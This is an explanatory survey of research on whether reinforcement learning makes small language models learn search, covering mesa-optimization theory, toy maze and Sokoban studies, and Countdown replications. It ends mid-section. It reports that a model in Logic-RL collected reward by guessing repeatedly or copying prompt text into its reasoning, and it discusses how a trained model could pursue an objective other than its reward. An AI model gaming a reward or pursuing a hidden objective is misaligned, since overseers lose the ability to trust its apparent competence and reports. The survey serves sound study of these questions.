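# Reinforcement learning on small language models as a test of learned search

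## Learned search and why small language models are used to study it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now commonly train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some experiments apply this method to small language models, with roughly 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on puzzles whose answers a short program can check. The experiments test whether rewarding correct final answers is enough to make a model try out solutions, check them and abandon the ones that fail.

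Search here means generating candidate solutions, testing them against a criterion and using the result to choose what to try next. Learned search is search that a network learns to perform through training, whereas a conventional chess program looks through possible moves using a procedure its programmers wrote.

### Optimizers that arise in training

The interest in learned search comes largely from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible parameter settings for those that improve a score, and the paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer.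 If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the paper's counterpart to "meta", for the level below). The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

The base objective is the criterion used by the training procedure, such as the reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion used by the network's own search, and no programmer specifies it. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a system might become a powerful optimizer without anyone intending it, and that it might optimize for something other than the reward.

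Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether it is one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle without doing any of the searching that its designer did. Similarly, a network could solve every puzzle in a test using memorized patterns. A high score is therefore weak evidence of search, and much of the experimental work consists of looking for stronger evidence.

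### Conditions that favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues also set out when training should be expected to produce a mesa-optimizer. Their main condition is diversity of tasks. They measure optimization power in bits, the number of times a search halves the space of possibilities, and suppose that a task comes in N variants, each of which needs its own strategy. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network able to do x bits of search whenever it runs, and it must spread the remainder over all N variants. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes

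(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the work done in training is shared among all the variants. The second does not, because a network that searches when it runs can put all of that effort into the current case. As an illustration, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x with two variants is 1, and the network's own search supplies about 2 per cent of the total. With ten variants, the best x is 5 and the share is 40 per cent. The model was presented as a toy with many questionable assumptions, and it shows only the direction of the effect.

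A preference for simple solutions also favours learned search. A list of every turn through a long maze takes many bits to write down, whereas a general method for getting through mazes is short. Training that favours compact solutions may therefore arrive at the method even if it only ever uses one maze. A model with greater capacity can represent a wider range of algorithms, which are more likely to include search, but a tight limit on capacity encourages compression, which search provides.

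Training and runtime conditions also affect whether a network learns to search. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the network in small steps, so it has to reach a search algorithm through intermediate versions that already improve the score. Penalizing running time discourages search, while letting the network store and recall intermediate results encourages it by giving the network longer to finish a computation. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that human-produced data may matter, because humans often act as optimizers and a system that models them may reuse the same optimization machinery.

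The authors argued for all of this without running experiments. They expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought producing it earlier would take an artificial setup.

### A toy study: transformers in mazes

One such set-up is a small network trained from scratch on a single kind of problem. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies, Valentine and colleagues (2023) planned to train networks resembling GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to find the shortest path through a maze. They chose maze-solving networks over pretrained language models because the structure of mazes and their solutions is well understood and the work needs little compute.

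The network receives each maze as a sequence of tokens, not a picture. Each grid position has its own token, and the input lists which positions connect, followed by the start and the target. The network must then produce the path one position at a time. Most of the training mazes in the original plan had no loops, so exactly one route joined any two points, and the example solutions contained no wrong turns.

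This arrangement gives the experimenters control that nobody has over a large language model. They choose the network's vocabulary and number of layers, as well as the mazes it trains on, including their size and whether they contain loops. They can also train it on one type of maze and test it on another, which helps show whether it has learned to search, because a network that searches should cope with unfamiliar mazes better than one that relies on memorized patterns. They also know that the network has not already learned anything from unknown internet text.

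*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) examined two networks, the better of which had about 9.6 million parameters. On new 6 × 6 mazes with forks and no loops, it produced the exact shortest path 82.4 per cent of the time. On 7 × 7 mazes, which were larger than the dense ones it had trained on, the figure fell to 29.3 per cent. It still reached the target in 98.4 per cent of those larger mazes, but only 29.7 per cent of its paths avoided going through walls.

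The team found a map of the maze inside the network. Simple classifiers could reconstruct the maze's walls from the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) at a single token. They also found a component that attended to the open neighbours of the current position. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) then studied two better networks of about 19 million parameters, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of their mazes. By switching internal features for individual maze connections on or off, they could make a network behave as though it were in a different maze, which shows that the network uses the map. Neither study identified a search procedure running over the map, an outcome described as fairly plausible in the original plan.

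### Whether toy findings transfer

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, doubt that finding search in a toy network would tell us much about large models. A forward pass, the run through the network's layers that produces one token, allows only a fixed number of steps. Textbook search repeats one operation many times, so the network would need a separate copy of that operation in each of many layers. They consider this a poor use of space and expect a stack of heuristics with some search-like parts instead. They compare this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits formed by years of slower calculation.

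If that is right, search in a large model will be varied and untidy, and may differ from one task to the next. Studying the much simpler search in toy networks might then teach us little about it.

A commenter on the post accepted this as an argument against applying findings from toy models directly to large ones, but replied that someone who does not yet know how an adult plans anything should start with something simple. Another disputed the premise about space, arguing that a network can do so many things at once that it could have room to repeat a search step in every layer if the step helped with enough different tasks. One of the post's authors agreed that toy models are better than nothing, but no longer expected them to explain much about a model like GPT-4.

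A later result from a toy setting narrows the objection. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network learned to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to prune those that run into obstacles. Erasing what 37 of the plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that do not carry the plan. So training can produce recognizable search. But this network is recurrent, meaning that it applies the same layers repeatedly, and Hobbhahn and Peigné had said that more recurrence would force them to rethink their arguments. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current AI agents internally optimize for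 a goal.

The dispute leaves a practical reason to experiment on models closer to the large ones, and how a modern language model is trained matters as much here as its size.

### How a modern language model is trained

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up language, facts and a good deal of arithmetic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Their makers have published all the training data.

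Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller and more selective body of text. For Olmo 3, this text contained 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer (also called chain of thought). After mid-training, and before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the model is called a base model. A base model may therefore already have seen many worked examples of trying and checking.

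In post-training, developers usually first fine-tune the model on example answers, and may then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning often comes last. The puzzle experiments concern outcome reinforcement learning, in which the model samples whole answers and receives a reward for the final result, and often for its format, but not for the intermediate steps. When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a second model to judge it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes its choice of program-checked rewards to the risk of noise in a learned judge drowning out the signal.

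The maze networks went through only one of these processes, next-token prediction, and only on mazes. They had no broad pretraining or mid-training and were never rewarded for their own answers. A small pretrained model trained with outcome reinforcement learning shares broad pretraining and reward-based training with frontier models, the most capable of their day, and in many cases mid-training too. It is still much smaller, and experimenters often skip the fine-tuning that normally comes before reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 project includes models made this way, with reinforcement learning applied directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model.

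A study of this kind uses the training stages of frontier models while keeping much of the control of a toy study. The experimenters still choose the puzzles, the reward and the starting model, and they have enough compute to repeat a run with one thing changed.

They usually give up knowledge of the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) point out in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that without this knowledge, nobody can establish which reasoning skills the base model already had, so it is hard to say what the reinforcement learning added. Ettinger and colleagues also warn that a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one if the mid-training data contained the test questions.

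### Search on the page and search inside the network

Unlike the maze networks, pretrained models can also search in writing. In Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle used in many of these experiments, a model might receive the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46. In its reasoning trace, it could add all three, note that 35 is too low, then go back and try 7 × 3 + 25, which gives 46. A reader can see the candidate, the test and the change of course in the trace. Each token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the text serves as memory and the search can take more steps than fit in one pass.

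A model might instead print the correct expression immediately. Any search would then have to happen in its activations, during the forward passes that produced those few tokens, and finding it would require examining the model's internals, as the maze and Sokoban researchers did with theirs. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues have proposed, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn an internal optimization process of this kind.

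The 2019 definition refers to a system that searches internally, so whether written search counts depends on what is meant by the system. Written search counts if the system is the model together with the text it writes, but not clearly if it is the network during a single forward pass. A claim that a language model has learned to search is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which system is meant.

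### Finding search and finding a misaligned objective

Evidence that a model searches does not by itself show what goal it is searching for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. In training, an agent that seeks doors would behave the same as one that seeks red things. Their behavior would differ only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the second agent would competently pursue the red objects instead of the doors.

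The Sokoban network is a real but harmless case of a mismatch between the training reward and what a network learned. Its reward deducted 0.1 for every step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values it assigns to paths do not reflect their length. The network still tends to take short routes, because a short path connects to its target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues could detect the mismatch because they had worked out how the network represents its plans.

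Countdown is much less useful for studying this question. The prompt contains the target number, and the reward goes to an expression that reaches it. If a model generates expressions and compares each with the target, that is good evidence of search, but it is little evidence about whether training has given the model any objective of its own, because the criterion came from the prompt. To study that, an experimenter would have to train the model where two different goals earn the same reward and then test it where they diverge, as with the blue doors. Ordinary Countdown has no such test, because the goal stated in the prompt is always the one the checker rewards.

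## Training on Countdown step by step, and what the replications found

Countdown suits the question of whether reward leads a model to search, because its rules are short and anyone can work out how many answers are possible. It is a poor test of the broader question of a model's own objectives.

### The rules and the number of possible answers

A Countdown puzzle consists of a few whole numbers and a target. The solver must combine the numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach the target, using brackets where necessary and each number at most once. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

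Versions written for language models may also require every number to appear. *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial that trains a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles with three or four numbers, enforces this rule. Its checker would reject 25 + 3 + 4, which also makes 32 but leaves out the 30. The prompt only limits the model to using each number once, so the model has to learn the stricter rule from its rewards.

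If every number must be used, the number of possible expressions is the number of ways to order the numbers, times the number of ways to choose the operations, times the number of ways to place the brackets. For three numbers this gives 3! × 4² × 2 = 192 expressions. For four it gives 4! × 4³ × 5 = 7,680, and for six about 31 million. These totals count equivalent expressions, such as 30 + 3 and 3 + 30, separately.

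Of the 7,680 expressions in the example, 16 make 32, and all of them are rearrangements of the same solution, so a random choice would succeed about once in 480 attempts. A computer can try all 7,680 almost instantly, but a language model that writes out its attempts cannot. Mini-R1 limits each answer to 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for dozens of attempts. A model can get far by listing combinations in any order when there are three numbers, but it needs to choose which ones to try when there are four.

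### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of puzzles. Each prompt contains the numbers, the target, and instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the final expression between another. In Mini-R1, the prompt also includes the first words of the answer, "Let me solve this step by step", and the model continues from there.

The model then samples several answers to the same puzzle, eight in Mini-R1. Sampling is random, so the answers differ, and one may reach the target when the others miss it.

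A short program marks each answer. It extracts the final expression, confirms that it contains the given numbers and only permitted symbols, and compares its value with the target. It does not check the arithmetic in the reasoning, so a trace full of mistakes earns full marks if the final expression is right. It also applies the rules more strictly than a human reader. The Mini-R1 tutorial introduces the game with an expression for 952 that its own checker would reject, because the expression uses the number 3 three times and the puzzle supplies it only once.

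A common scheme gives a reward of 0.1 for the correct format, including the required tags, and another 0.9 for a correct result. Mini-R1 rewards format and correctness equally.

Finally, the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then receives the next batch of puzzles. It is never given a worked solution.

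### From rewards to an update: PPO and GRPO

Most of these experiments update the model with one of two algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both make a token more likely if the answer turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference between the actual and expected result is called the advantage, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected result.

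PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. If the value model predicts 0.3 and the answer earns 1, the advantage is positive. PPO also limits the size of each change, to prevent a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once. It divides a token's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones, and once this ratio passes a set bound, such as 1.2, raising it further brings no benefit.

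Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that training a value model for a language model is expensive. GRPO does without one and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same puzzle. If the G answers in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.325 and their standard deviation is about 0.39. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58.

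Dividing by the standard deviation makes format count for as much as correctness when the answers' rewards differ only because of format. If no answer is correct and only one has the right format, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the well-formatted answer again gets 1.73. This helps explain why Mini-R1's model had learned the format by about step 50 but still solved only a quarter of the puzzles at step 100.

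In GRPO, every token in a trace receives the same advantage. If a trace contains three failed attempts and then a correct one, the update makes the failed attempts more likely too, along with the words that lead from one attempt to the next. A reward for the final result can therefore strengthen trying and checking, even though those steps are not rewarded separately. The update also strengthens everything else in the trace, and only training over many groups of traces separates useful habits from accidental ones.

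It is unclear how much the choice of algorithm matters. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared three algorithms on logic puzzles. PPO reached the highest accuracy but was slow, and GRPO did worst. For Countdown, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found no significant difference between PPO and GRPO in preliminary tests.

### Why some answers must already be correct

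If every answer in a group earns the same reward, that reward is also the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the puzzle. The format reward helps only at first. Once all the answers have the right format, every wrong one earns 0.1, so a group with no correct answers again has zero advantages.

How often this happens depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it solves a puzzle with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is

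1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p at 0.05, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 34 per cent. With p at 0.001, it is 0.8 per cent, so more than 99 groups in 100 contain no correct answer to learn from. Random guessing on the four-number example would produce a correct answer in about one group in 60. Larger groups raise the chance only in proportion to their size. With 64 answers and p at 0.001, it is still about 6 per cent.

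On easy puzzles, a model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time gets all eight answers right in about two groups out of three, and it learns nothing from those groups either. Experimenters therefore need puzzles that the starting model solves only some of the time.

PPO has much the same limitation. If a model never succeeds, the value model learns to expect failure, and the advantages shrink towards zero.

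Liu and colleagues checked this condition on competition mathematics by giving several base models eight attempts at each question. All the models produced some correct answers, and the Qwen2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did best. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why so many replications use Qwen2.5.

Calling the learned behavior "emergent" is also complicated, because outcome reward selects among answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. Training can make a rare behavior common, and as the success rate rises, the model can begin to solve puzzles that were previously too hard.

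### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the run that others copied

The Countdown experiments imitate a much larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 685 billion parameters, about 230 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter models used for Countdown.

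DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and gave equal weight to the format of the answers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers to each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

The answers also grew longer, and DeepSeek-AI reported that they contained more reflection and more exploration of alternative approaches. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem. DeepSeek-AI called this change an "aha moment" and linked it to a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait".

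After 8,200 steps, the experimenters doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy at that point to the change. The company therefore overstated the case when it attributed the longer answers solely to the model's own adaptation.

### The smaller replications

Pan, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Countdown in January 2025 in *TinyZero*, a public code repository. They reported that a 3-billion-parameter base model developed search and self-verification "all on its own", and that anyone could reproduce the effect for less than $30. They also reported that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed to learn to reason. The repository's introduction doesn't give final scores or the models' success rates before training, so it is hard to tell why the smaller model failed. It may have been unable to learn the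 skill, or it may have solved too few puzzles at the start to receive a useful training signal.

The claimed cost is plausible. Mini-R1's main run used four Nvidia H100 GPUs for about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $48.

Lian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning is all you need*, also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown and then tested it on other tasks. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 13.0 to 27.4 per cent. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, it rose from 60.9 to 69.7 per cent under the same prompt.

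Some of these gains may come from format. When Lian gave the untrained model the new prompt, its score under GSM8K's strict marking rose from 29.3 to 55.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning then added 9.8 points. A benchmark score can therefore rise substantially because the model has started to give its answers in the required format.

Other groups used different tasks. In the SimpleRL project, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on 8,000 problems from MATH. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned the same starting model on solutions to the same problems, its average fell to 26.5 per cent, which shows that exposure to the problems does not explain the gain.

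The starting score is less certain. Liu and colleagues tested the same base model on the same five benchmarks, and it averaged 38.2 per cent when given the questions without a template. With DeepSeek-R1's template, it scored almost zero. The two groups' evaluations may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a better prompt could account for up to 8 points of SimpleRL's 18.6-point gain. Liu and colleagues concluded that an unsuitable template can destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

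Xie and colleagues chose knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is the knave and Oliver is the knight. A puzzle with n people has only 2ⁿ possible answers, so a random guess is right once in 8 times with three people and once in 128 times with seven. Correct answers are therefore easier to find than in Countdown with four numbers.

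Their model trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On eight-person puzzles, which were absent from its training data, accuracy rose from 1 to 67 per cent. That result is evidence against memorization, although the model could have learned a method of deduction that needs little trial and error.

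The reward in Logic-RL also depended on the format of the response. The model found ways to collect reward without reasoning, such as guessing repeatedly or copying a phrase from the prompt into the space for its reasoning. So Xie and colleagues tightened the format rules until the reward favoured traces with what they considered genuine reasoning. Some of the style of the final traces may come from these rules.

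| Run | Starting model | Task | Training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 685B | Mathematics, coding, logic | 10,400 steps, 16 answers per question | AIME 2024: 15.6% → 77.9% |
| *TinyZero* | Qwen2.5-3B, base | Countdown, multiplication | Two processors, under $30 (claimed) | Search and self-verification; no scores in the introduction |
| *Mini-R1* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Countdown, sample of 50,000 puzzles | 450 steps, 8 answers per puzzle, 4 H100s for about 6 hours | About 50% solved |
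| Lian | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Countdown | 850 steps, 2 answers per group | MATH: 13.0% → 27.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues (SimpleRL-Zero) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 8,000 MATH problems | 8 answers per problem | Five-benchmark average: 30.2% → 48.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Under 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles | 3,600 steps | Average accuracy: 19% → 89% |

### Starting models, seeds and missing controls

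The models marked "Instruct" in the table had already gone through instruction tuning, which trained them to answer questions and may have included step-by-step solutions. Lian calls the starting point a base model, but it is not one in the sense used here. Lian's run and Mini-R1 both started from instruction-tuned models, so they are weaker tests of emergence than TinyZero. However, Xie and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found nearly identical training curves, which suggests that instruction tuning made little difference in their setting.

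SimpleRL starts from a base model, but one specialized in mathematics. A second version fine-tuned the model on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. That version averaged 50.9 per cent, but because of the fine-tuning, it provides little evidence about whether reward alone produces the behaviour.

A distilled reasoner would be an even less suitable starting point. It is a small model fine-tuned on traces from a stronger reasoning model, so it has already learned to imitate checking and backtracking. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) uses models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, as examples of models that already have the "aha" behaviour. Reinforcement learning on such a model can show whether reward preserves or increases reflection, but not whether reward creates it. None of the runs in the table started from a distilled reasoner.

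Repeated runs are scarce. Neither TinyZero's introduction nor Lian's paper reports results for several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Repeats and careful settings matter because training can become unstable. In the Mini-R1 tutorial, the first runs did so after about 150 steps, and the author then halved the learning rate and weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lian used the same learning rate and penalty as those unstable runs, with groups of only two answers. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if the rewards differ and both zero if they are equal, so the size of the difference has no effect.

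Another useful run would reward format alone. If that model wrote as many attempts and checks as one rewarded for correct answers, the reward for correctness could not be the cause. Measuring the starting model with several prompts would guard against the template problem that Liu and colleagues identified. Almost all the small runs also use Qwen2.5 models, and Liu and colleagues obtained only a minimal gain from a Llama model without extra mathematical pretraining.

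### What the Countdown traces contain

The published traces show parts of search, but the search can be poor. After 80 training steps, Lian's model received the numbers 73, 77 and 39 and the target 43. It added all three and wrote that 189 was too high. It then tried two other combinations, added all three again in a different order, rejected 189 again, and finally reached 39 + 77 − 73 = 43. The model generated candidates and tested them against the target, but it made little use of the results, since it repeated a sum it had already rejected.

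One successful trace from Mini-R1 contains a faulty check. The model had to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It first tried 55 + 39 − 16, which is correct, but miscalculated the result as 68 and rejected it as too low. Two attempts later it tried 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in another order, and got 78. The checker gave the trace full marks. If we counted attempts and checks, this would look like successful search, but the model needed to keep searching only because it had made an arithmetic mistake.

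The two runs also developed in opposite directions. In Mini-R1, the model reasoned in sentences until about step 200, then switched to listing combinations and marking each as too high or too low. Lian's model was listing combinations by step 80 and reasoning more selectively by step 300. Both runs started from the same model and used almost the same prompt, but they differed in group size and other settings. Without repeated seeds, there is no way to tell whether those differences or chance caused the divergence.

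Lian describes the later stage as trial and error with backtracking, but the example given for it goes directly to the answer, with no failed attempt to back out of. In it, the model subtracts 72 from 95 to get 23, then adds 39 to reach the target of 62. In another trace, the model made a general remark about which operations might help, then printed a correct expression without showing any candidates or tests.

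### The dispute over the "aha moment"

Xie and colleagues note that "aha moment" can mean either the sudden appearance of complex reasoning during training or the model writing a phrase such as "aha moment" in a trace. Their model never wrote the phrase. It showed reflection, exploration and verification by step 10, and words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common. They concluded that reinforcement learning probably involves no sudden aha moment.

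Behaviour that appears by step 10 may well have been there before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving base models 500 questions from MATH. They searched the answers for reflective keywords and used a language model to cross-check the results. Nearly all the base models produced some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

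The growth in answer length is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues traced part of it to the usual GRPO formula, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalised 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but 0.00058 if it has 1,000. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours long ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, answers stopped getting longer once the reward had levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter.

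Several public implementations of PPO have the same bias, although the algorithm as originally defined does not. They include SimpleRL's code and verl, the library TinyZero is built on. Longer answers in the SimpleRL and TinyZero runs are therefore weak evidence that the models had learned to search for longer.

Answer length did not rise consistently. In Lian's run it fell until step 400 and then fluctuated, and longer answers tended to contain worse reasoning. In SimpleRL it first fell because the base model had been writing both prose and program code, and the reward soon discouraged the code. In one trace that Lian presents as an "aha moment", the model writes "But wait" after a mistake and revises its expression. The final answer is (84 − 24) − (63 − 2), which equals −1, not 36 as the trace states.

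Two studies from 2026 examine these signs in many more traces. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated where models get the word "wait". They examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a 500-problem selection from MATH rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In one 32-billion-parameter model, it appeared 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases that might open a correction, such as "hold on" or "let me check", did not replace it.

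Models usually picked up the word "wait" from training data. In Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at each stage of its training, the word was rare after pretraining but appeared about 4 times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, when the data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. Of 14 models that started without the word and learned from reasoning traces, 13 began using it. The comparison shows at which training stage the word appeared, but not which examples were responsible. Many of the series also consist of a single training run, although one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with two seeds reached nearly equal accuracies of 74.4 and 74.2 per cent.

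The one exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which began to write "wait" during reinforcement learning, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect the word was already latent in the base model, because its pretraining included a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data. They could not confirm this without access to that data.

These findings are about the word "wait", and a model can search without writing it. Lian's model tested its candidates by writing "too high" and "too low". The 17 models may therefore still have searched, but the findings show that accuracy can rise a great deal without the most familiar sign of reconsideration. A sudden rise in "wait" is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning has created, since the model may have learned the word in earlier training.

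d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy instead. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They saved the models at regular intervals and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label more than a million traces. About 6.3 per cent contained a change of strategy. Such changes did not become more common during training, and traces that contained them were typically less accurate.

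Changing strategy may not be what lowers accuracy, because a model is more likely to reconsider when a problem is hard, and hard problems have lower success rates anyway. The study's stricter definition of an "aha moment" partly addresses this by comparing traces for the same problem. It requires that earlier versions of the model failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and that the current version does better when it changes strategy than it does on average. Events that met all these conditions were extremely rare.

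The training in that study was also less effective than in the replications. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 31 to 35 per cent on mathematics and remained close to zero on Rush Hour, the task most like a search puzzle. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically increase reconsideration, but weaker evidence about runs such as TinyZero or Logic-RL, whose developers reported that their models learned the puzzle.

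The result can also depend on how search is measured. Keyword counts miss search expressed in words they don't look for, and they include phrases that match a keyword when no search takes place. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a later project on many base models, used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as backtracking, verification and enumerating cases. Kou and colleagues warn that such labels can show the opposite trend from the one human readers find, although d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report good agreement between their own labels and human judgments.

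Countdown avoids much of this problem because a program can check the intermediate attempts as well as the final answer. The program can extract each expression from a trace, recalculate its value, and record whether the model judged it correctly or had already tried the same combination. Comparing these records for the starting model and each later version would show whether reward makes the model search better or only makes its writing look more like a search.

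## Which behaviours a model needs before training starts

Most small replications started from Qwen2.5 models, so they cannot show whether a different model would learn the same habits from the same reward. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

They trained both models on Countdown with PPO, using TinyZero's code. Each run lasted 250 steps of 256 puzzles, with four sampled answers per puzzle, for a total of about 256,000 answers. Half the puzzles had three numbers and the rest had four. A correct expression earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long.

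Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers grew much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60 per cent, and Llama at about 30. Since the puzzles, reward and algorithm were the same, Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models themselves. They suspected that Qwen already had some reasoning habits that Llama lacked, and that the reward could strengthen such habits but not create them.

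### Four behaviours and how the researchers counted them

The study focuses on four behaviours that depart from working straight through a problem. The numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, with a target of 32, can illustrate them.

Verification means checking a result against the goal, as when a model writes that 30 + 4 − 3 makes 31, not the target of 32. Backtracking means explicitly giving up on an approach and trying another, such as dropping 30 + 4 and starting again from 30 − 25. Subgoal setting means stating an intermediate result to aim for, such as making 8 first. Backward chaining means reasoning from the target towards the given numbers. For example, 32 is 8 × 4, so the model has to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.

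Verification tests a candidate and backtracking changes course when the test fails, so together they are close to the definition of search used here. Subgoals and backward chaining can shorten a search by narrowing down what to try.

Gandhi and colleagues counted the behaviours by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, four questions about each trace. Each question gave examples of one behaviour and asked for the number of distinct occurrences. An example of verification was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". The researchers then averaged the counts over many traces.

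Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed substantially more of all four behaviours than Llama-3.2-3B. The paper charts these rates but doesn't print the figures. Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, generally showed more of the behaviours than the small Llama but still less than the small Qwen, and it rarely backtracked. A larger model therefore does not automatically backtrack more, and differences in training data more likely explain the gap between the families.

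During training, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen's traces as its accuracy rose, while Llama's traces contained little of either throughout. This is only a correlation. The behaviours were counted per trace, so longer answers tend to have higher counts, and Qwen's answers had become much longer. The researchers had to change the behaviours to find out whether they mattered.

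### Priming Llama with examples

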